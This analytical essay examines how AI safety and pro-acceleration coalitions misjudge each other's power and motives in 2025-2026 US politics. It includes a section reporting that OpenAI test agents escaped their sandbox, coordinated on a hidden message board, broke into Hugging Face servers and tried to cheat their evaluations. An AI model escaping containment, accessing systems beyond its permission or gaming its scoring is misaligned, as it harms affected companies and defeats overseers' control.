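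Andreessen's claim of a six-decade campaign against technology goes beyond what any record could support. It treats environmentalists, corporate ethics officers and people worried about human extinction as one opponent, although many of them have never worked together and some disagree about AI. An opponent defined this broadly is bound to look powerful, because it gets credit for every regulation that any of them won.

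Anthropic's statement about "vast resources" was fair when the company made it. Leading the Future had launched with about $100 million, while Public First Action had reportedly raised nearly $50 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). By the autumn, however, safety advocates would have been wrong to think that the rival network was still outspending their side on congressional candidates.

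She might have got the wrong idea from Leading the Future itself, which had announced $140 million. In July, Molly White's publication Citation Needed counted $75.8 million raised by the network's three super PACs. Donors had promised some of the larger sum without paying it, or had paid it to affiliated groups. The network later had just over $20 million left after spending at least $54 million, which fits the lower figure. An opponent who thought $140 million was available for attack advertisements would have overestimated the super PACs' funds by about 85 per cent.

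She may have made that mistake by believing her opponents, which neither selective memory nor a wish to rally her own side would explain. A group that wants to deter politicians gains by looking richer than it is. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates who might support stricter regulation.

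Bores's explanation of his defeat is harder to judge. After he lost the primary in June, he blamed AI "oligarchs". Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him, but Public First spent nearly twice as much to elect him, and he lost narrowly, by 39 per cent to 35. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Still, attacking a candidate may change more votes per dollar than praising him, so Bores could be right despite his allies' larger budget.

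The answer also depends on which donors count as opponents. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes, mainly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million. Elon Musk gave $486 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). The safety side was far outspent if all of this counts as AI money, but these donors have other interests, and some of the money went to Trump's own super PAC. Musk's spending also had little success, since only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won.

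Carson made the opposite error with "crushing blow." Leading the Future lost its most expensive general election race, but it had helped keep Bores out of Congress and still had money for 2028. More importantly, it mainly needs to stop laws from passing, which is easier than getting them through Congress. Hunt's remark about 60 votes was partisan, but it described the safety side's position more accurately than Carson's did.

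The effect on politicians who were never targeted is the hardest part to measure. If a legislator dropped an AI bill in 2025 because she had heard about the $140 million, election results would not show it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. This is a prediction, though it may be true of members who watched the results in South Carolina.

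Election spending is also only part of political influence. Companies can lobby officials directly, and donors can pay for research and policy staff. Both networks have nonprofit arms that do not have to name their donors, so the campaign money is only partly visible.

### Interests and motives

Each coalition treats its opponents' financial interests as their motives. Anthropic would benefit from rules that burden its rivals, so Sacks concludes that it wants the rules for that reason. Andreessen's firm is among the largest investors in AI companies, so his critics conclude that he opposes regulation to protect his investments. Both interests are real and give the other side a reason to be suspicious, but a person can profit from a policy and also believe that it is right.

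SB 53 provides a partial test of Sacks's charge. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year, so the law applied to Anthropic but not to the startups that Sacks accused the company of hurting. Amodei says Anthropic supported the exemption and proposed an early version of it. He was defending his company, but readers can verify the exemption itself in the text of the law.

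A critic could reply that Anthropic's real rivals are other large developers. If Anthropic already did most of what the law required, complying would cost it little and might cost them more. The exemption is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic used this law to crush startups, but only weak evidence against the idea that it expected some commercial advantage.

The charge of fear-mongering depends on whether the fear is sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the claim that AI safety is merely a commercial tactic "a convenient line for the accelerationists". Carson says employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X have given money to Public First Action, which is some evidence that the fear extends beyond the company that might profit from it. An OpenAI employee who donates is helping a group that her employer's rival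 also funds, so she is unlikely to be acting out of commercial interest. Public First Action does not publish its donors, so this evidence rests on Carson's word.

OpenAI's employees also objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. They may have feared AI itself or disliked the company's connection with an unpopular campaign. Neither motive would show what Clark or Amodei believes. Similarly, a survey of AI researchers could show that many experts are afraid of AI without showing that a particular executive is.

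Some of the record does not fit the accusation that the industry buys politicians. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and ended up supporting state AI regulation that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, called for federal safeguards. Politicians do not always do what their backers want, and groups often back people who already agree with them. Foushee promised to regulate chatbots after Public First supported her, but this is not evidence that the group bought her opinion.

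The same caution applies to accusations that Anthropic bought elections. The Associated Press described one of Public First's super PACs as funded by Anthropic, but Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections. Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to the network. The restriction may matter less than it seems, since Anthropic's money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. It is still a mistake to count all of Anthropic's contribution as election spending.

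Haworth's word "intimidate" has better support. Leading the Future openly opposes candidates it thinks undermine a national framework. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose strategy was to raise a huge fund and punish politicians who wanted rules it opposed. A supporter might call this accountability, but both words describe an attempt to make legislators consider the consequences of opposing the industry. On the other side, Guardrails Alliance has likewise promised to oppose candidates the industry supports.

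The stated positions are also closer than words like "doomerism" and "unbridled control" imply. Amodei wrote that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, which is close to what Leading the Future asks for. Leading the Future's co-strategist Zac Moffatt said in September 2026 that it wanted "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities". The two sides could still disagree completely about what a national law should require and whether states may act before Congress does. Amodei also does not speak for everyone who fears AI. In a CNBC survey, 52 per cent of registered voters thought companies should pause developing advanced AI until Congress passes relevant rules, which goes well beyond a duty to publish safety protocols.

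### Three readings of the same words

Sacks's attack on Anthropic is consistent with all three views of the devil shift. He may have sincerely misread the company, perhaps because he found it hard to believe that a well-informed person could fear a technology he admired. He may have known that "principally responsible" was too strong and used it to rally investors and founders. Or he may have been roughly right about Anthropic's commercial motives and wrong only about its influence.

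Bores's view of the industry's power is equally hard to determine. In June he blamed oligarchs for his defeat, and in November he called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". The first remark makes the industry sound powerful, while the second makes its support sound harmful to candidates. He may reasonably have changed his mind after seeing the election results. But each remark was also useful when he made it, since the first explained his defeat and the second encouraged other candidates to stand up to the industry.

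Researchers could get better evidence by asking people on both sides, in confidence, what national law they think the other side would accept and how large they think its budget is. If Carson privately feared an opponent that he publicly called beaten, his public statements would look like campaigning. If Sacks described Anthropic the same way in private as he did on X, he would probably believe what he said, whether or not it was true.

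## What a contested AI event does to the conflict

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to do this and did not notice for several days. An accident on this scale could have led the AI safety and pro-acceleration coalitions to agree on a danger, or given them another reason to accuse each other.

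### Two predictions

If the bias view is right, a contested event should harden a conflict. Hardly anyone sees such an event firsthand, so people fill the gaps with what they already believe. Someone who thinks advanced AI is hard to control will conclude that nobody controlled the AI, while someone who thinks developers exaggerate its powers will conclude that the test was badly run. Each side then asks for what it already wanted, which looks like opportunism to its opponents. Each expects the other to benefit from the event and raises money to prevent that, which gives the other a real reason for alarm and sets off the vicious circle.

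Softening would start with facts that neither side can deny. Some members of a coalition may find its old position embarrassing given those facts, and leave or change what they say. Policy brokers may then find more support, because a legislator who would not vote for rules against a hypothetical danger may vote to stop a real accident from happening again.

| What to look at | If the event hardens the conflict | If the event softens it |
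|---|---|---|
| Accounts of the cause | Each side's account follows from its earlier beliefs | Both sides accept the same basic facts |
| Opponents' motives | Each side trusts the other less, though the other's conduct is no worse | Trust rises, especially in opponents who give something up |
| Opponents' power | Estimates rise by more than the power itself | Estimates follow real gains and losses |
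| Money | Both sides raise and spend more | Some donors hesitate or switch |
| Members | Coalitions close ranks | Members break ranks |
| Legislation | Each side backs its own bills | People from both sides back the same bill |

Perceptions of an opponent's power and malice could also move in opposite directions. After an accident, an industry lobbyist might decide that safety advocates are sincere and about to win. She would think better of them but fear them more, and she might be right about both their motives and their power.

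### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit security flaws, with weaker safeguards than customers get. The agents were supposed to work offline and, for the most part, separately, but they found ways onto the internet and left each other messages on an improvised message board. When they got stuck, some tried to cheat on the test by looking for the answers on other companies' systems. At Hugging Face they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, but the break-in did not improve their scores.

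Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so the next day.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices studying how the agents had behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board during the week the researchers examined. The agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

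People disagreed at first about whether to blame the AI or the company. OpenAI's July announcement stressed how capable the models were. Hendrix (2026) reports in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that many observers saw this as an attempt to shift the blame away from OpenAI's executives and engineers. Security experts quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’* suggested that OpenAI had failed to isolate the test properly.

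By late August this disagreement had narrowed. OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in May, and that the managers who handled a related outage in July had not grasped what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment, or how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, had failed as badly as security. People could now blame the agents, the engineers or both without disputing OpenAI's facts, which is roughly how the conflict should begin to soften.

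People disagreed for longer about how serious the attack was. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, cites researchers who found it noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, agreed with an engineer who thought OpenAI's first account read like marketing, and pointed out that the company had switched off safeguards that might have prevented the attack. He still thought the attack should be a wake-up call. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

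An independent inquiry might have settled more of this, but people on both sides questioned the independence of the one that took place. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. David Sacks, who had left his White House job as AI adviser in March but still chaired the president's science council, complained that METR was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. The LessWrong reader wanted an investigator with the powers of the federal agency that examines plane crashes, which Sacks would also have found harder to dismiss.

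### One break-in, two lessons

The first big fight over how to respond was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, describes how it developed within a week of OpenAI's announcement. Safety advocates expected worse attacks once open-weight models caught up with the best closed ones, which many people estimated were three to six months ahead. Users can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded.

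Dozens of companies led by Nvidia drew the opposite lesson and formed an alliance to build open AI tools for defence. Hugging Face itself was a good example for them. It said it had detected the intruders only with help from a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model refused to assist. Many of these companies had just signed a letter urging the American government not to ban open models.

So each side treated the break-in as a reason for what it already wanted, which fits the hardening prediction. But people can disagree in this way without misjudging anything. An open model can help both attackers and defenders, and Marcus thought the net effect was hard to assess.

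The companies also did not split neatly into two sides. OpenAI, whose closed models had carried out the attack, eventually signed the letter in favour of open ones, and so did Google. Anthropic stayed out of the alliance, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had never called for a ban on open models and would not support one. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain capability, open or closed, before its release. His statement contradicted the view that Anthropic wanted to outlaw its open competitors, though a suspicious reader could answer that a costly enough test might have the same effect as a ban.

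### When company leaders asked for a slower pace

At the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* lists the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the signatories, and notes that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

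In September Amodei published an essay arguing for a slowdown. Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* quotes him saying that an extra year or two spent on making AI safer could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*. OpenAI was also the most supportive of the bipartisan talks then under way in the Senate, as Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. The negotiators wanted a binding law that would let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe.

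This was a considerable change for an industry whose best-funded political network was campaigning for light regulation. If agreement among leaders eases a conflict, people on both sides should have begun to think better of the companies' motives.

Some safety advocates welcomed the letter. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called it "great news" and was pleased that it put the companies partly on the same side as campaigners for a pause. Before the letter appeared, he had described protesters marching on the companies' headquarters, half to shame the executives and half to encourage them as secret allies. But he also put the chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the letter at about 30 per cent. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups warning of extinction from AI, thought the letter was too little, too late.

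The administration and its allies responded much more coldly. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves. He said he would support this if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but if they insisted on new regulation first, he would regard it as "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. Donald Trump wrote the next day that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Vice President JD Vance told reporters that it felt strange that so many companies were begging for regulation and that it seemed "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

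Vance's remark treated the number of companies that agreed as grounds for suspicion. Agreement among rivals can be a sign of a cartel, the word Sacks used. It could more naturally be read as evidence that Anthropic had not designed the rules to hurt its rivals, since they would be unlikely to support such rules. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reports that in October 2025 Sacks accused only Anthropic of regulatory capture. By September 2026, the companies' agreement had led him to accuse OpenAI as well.

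### Whether the suspicion was reasonable

Sacks's demand that the companies slow down first made some sense as a test of their motives, because companies can easily call for rules without meaning it. Suppose he starts out 80 per cent sure that a company's safety talk is cynical. He thinks a cynical company would call for rules after such an accident with a probability of 0.9, and a sincere one with a probability of 0.95. Hearing the call should then lower his certainty only to about 79 per cent (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and 0.72/0.91 ≈ 0.79).

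He ought to learn more from actions that require the company to make a sacrifice. If he thinks a cynical company would delay its own training with a probability of 0.2 and a sincere one with a probability of 0.6, seeing a delay should lower his confidence that the company is cynical from 80 per cent to about 57 per cent. OpenAI did delay some of its largest training runs after the break-in, and Altman postponed selling shares to the public until the next year, saying the company was focusing on safety.

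Sacks answered this too, arguing that the companies faced enormous legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers wanted predictable models anyway, so slowing down was "simply good business". If he is right, a cynical company would be as likely to slow down as a sincere one, and he should stay at 80 per cent. The arithmetic is valid either way, but bias could still affect the 0.2, since someone who dislikes a company can nearly always think of a selfish reason for whatever it does.

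A sincere company might also refuse to do what the test requires. Astral Codex Ten guessed that taking any one company out of the race would slow AI by less than 10 per cent, because its staff and money would go elsewhere. Sacks replied, in effect, that two companies made up the frontier and only had to agree with each other. In the same post he mocked the idea of relaxing antitrust law so that they could. Antitrust lawyers warn against deals between two dominant firms to hold back a product, so he was asking the companies to prove their good faith by taking a legal risk he would not help to remove.

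The way the companies treat their staff is a better argument against the charge of cynicism. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, observed that people who talk publicly about the risk of extinction tend to be former employees, because current ones feel pressure to keep quiet. A company that used fear as marketing would want them to talk. This evidence isn't conclusive, since employers discourage careless talk for many reasons, but an outsider could check it.

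It is hard to say that the break-in hardened Sacks's opinion of Anthropic, because his opinion was already so low. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article on a partisan site, traces his accusations back to May 2025. He said then that superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry, but that Anthropic was exaggerating it to serve an "agenda". In August 2026 he said much the same about Amodei's proposals for federal oversight, which he likened to queuing at a driving licence office. His September post would look like a reaction to the summer's events to anyone who had not seen these earlier statements.

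### The record up to December

By mid-October, the funding pattern no longer fit the hardening prediction that both sides would spend more. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the main pro-acceleration network received no new donations between July and September, while safety groups kept announcing more. According to a colleague, the investor Ron Conway, one of the network's founding donors, regretted giving. The network had even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored a bill to let the government shut down AI systems.

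Hashim and Irwin attribute much of this to the rogue AI incidents and the backlash that followed. They write for an outlet close to the safety side. There were also other causes, including OpenAI staff's anger over their president's donations. The network also still had money, so it did not urgently need new donations.

The safety coalition meanwhile gained allies who used to distrust it. In a September discussion on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled that much of the left had seen safety advocates as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies, and their warnings as a marketing trick. After the break-in, anger about data centres merged with fear of AI that nobody controls. Suspicion did soften, but between the safety coalition and a third group. The pro-acceleration side may well have seen growing hostility instead, because its opponents had suddenly multiplied.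 Trump's "conspiracy" could be a hostile description of this real change.

In September, Basu (2026) called consensus on federal AI rules almost unimaginable that year in *Washington's AI paralysis*. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By 4 December, three serious bills were on the table. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Members of both parties drafted one of the bills.

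This is a large change in what Congress might do, but it came mostly from voters replacing its members. It doesn't show that anyone in either coalition had come to think better of the other. AI's role in the result is also uncertain. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more named corruption or the cost of living.

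The two sides described their new positions differently. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, declared in the title of a statement that his side, which he calls "the pro-human movement", was winning (Kleinman, 2026, *Statement*). People who overrate their opponents' power should not feel that they are winning. Sacks predicted on a podcast released on 7 November that the Democrats' rules would end in "a surveillance and censorship state" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet*). He was right that many Democrats wanted the government to approve new models, since some had campaigned on it. His claim that they wanted to censor opinions was an inference from how he thought officials had treated social media companies during the pandemic.

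Safety advocates may have been too optimistic about their power. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thought an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but the president could veto it, and an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The coalition was also divided over strategy. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute between people who want developers to stop advancing AI and people who would rather keep the most responsible developers in the lead.

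The administration's conduct was milder than its language. A new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risk in October and later gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe one Democratic bill that would require approval before a model's release as a formal version of what the administration already did. A safety advocate who judged the White House by Trump's posts would have thought its position was further from hers than it was.

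People who had to discuss the details in the same room also sounded calmer. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate in early December between the head of a technology industry association, a Republican legislator from Utah and a privacy advocate. All three thought AI needed more oversight, but they disagreed about whether federal law should override state law, which was already the main disagreement between the two campaign networks before the election. This is limited evidence, because none of the three speaks for either coalition and people tend to be polite on panels.

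### A survey that starts before the next event

None of this shows whether the coalitions privately thought worse of each other in December than in June. The Lake Tahoe surveys came before and after a settlement, and the Swedish ones covered four years of committee work, so neither can show what a sudden shock does. The claim that a contested event makes the devil shift worse is an inference from how people interpret evidence, with some support from Katz's finding in New York that losers and people with extreme beliefs misjudge influence most.

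To test it, researchers would have to begin surveying both coalitions before an incident. They could recruit 100 people from each, question them in confidence every six months, and add a round two or three weeks after any major incident. If changes in individual answers between rounds had a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, a group of 100 would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.6 points. With 25 people, the average change would have to be about 1.1 points for the same chance of detection.

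Everyone would rate the influence of both coalitions on federal AI law. A panel of neutral raters, perhaps former officials from other policy fields, would do the same after reading an identical record of bills, votes and budgets. If *P* is the opponents' average rating of a coalition's power and *N* is the neutral raters' average, the change in exaggeration between two rounds is

(*P*₂ − *N*₂) − (*P*₁ − *N*₁)

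Suppose pro-acceleration members rate the safety coalition's power at 6 before an incident and 8 after it. If neutral raters go from 5 to 7, the exaggeration hasn't changed, and the members have noticed that their opponents are stronger. If the neutral raters only go from 5 to 5.5, the exaggeration has grown by 1.5 points. Even if the neutral raters always rate the safety coalition a point too low, that error cancels when one round is subtracted from the other. It would not cancel if the news swayed the raters too, which is a reason to give them the record rather than the headlines.

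Testing whether each side exaggerates the other's malice requires different questions. Besides asking which law the other side would accept, researchers could ask people what share of the other side's members believe their own public warnings, then compare those guesses with the members' confidential answers. People may describe their own motives too favorably, so it would help to collect predictions of conduct as well. Before any accident, a pro-acceleration lobbyist could predict whether OpenAI would delay a model at its own expense if its agents attacked another company, and a safety advocate could predict whether the White House would ever require outside auditors. Researchers could then compare the predictions with what happened to see who had judged too harshly.

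The researchers should also ask what people think happened. If both coalitions agree that the agents acted without instructions and the company missed the warnings, but still trust each other less, agreeing on the facts is not enough to soften the conflict.

A coalition can appear to grow more hostile to its opponents when its less hostile members leave. Suppose 60 of 100 members of a pro-acceleration coalition rate their opponents' dishonesty at 7 and the other 40 rate it at 4, for an average of 5.8. If an accident drives out the 40, the average rises to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about the opponents. Something like this may have happened in 2026, when donors such as Conway lost their enthusiasm and Sacks did not. Researchers can avoid mistaking a change in membership for a change in opinion by following the same people throughout, whichever side they end up on.

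Timing would be harder to deal with, because events come in clusters. The break-in was in July, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, drew enormous attention in September, and the election was in November. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in the week of that resignation as in the year before. Surveys in June and December could not separate the effects of these events. Researchers could see roughly when opinions changed by randomly splitting each coalition into groups surveyed in different months, though each comparison would include fewer people.

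Finally, they could compare each person's confidential answers with that person's public posts from the same weeks. If only the posts turn harsher after an accident, people are using the accident to campaign, but their opinions of each other haven't changed.
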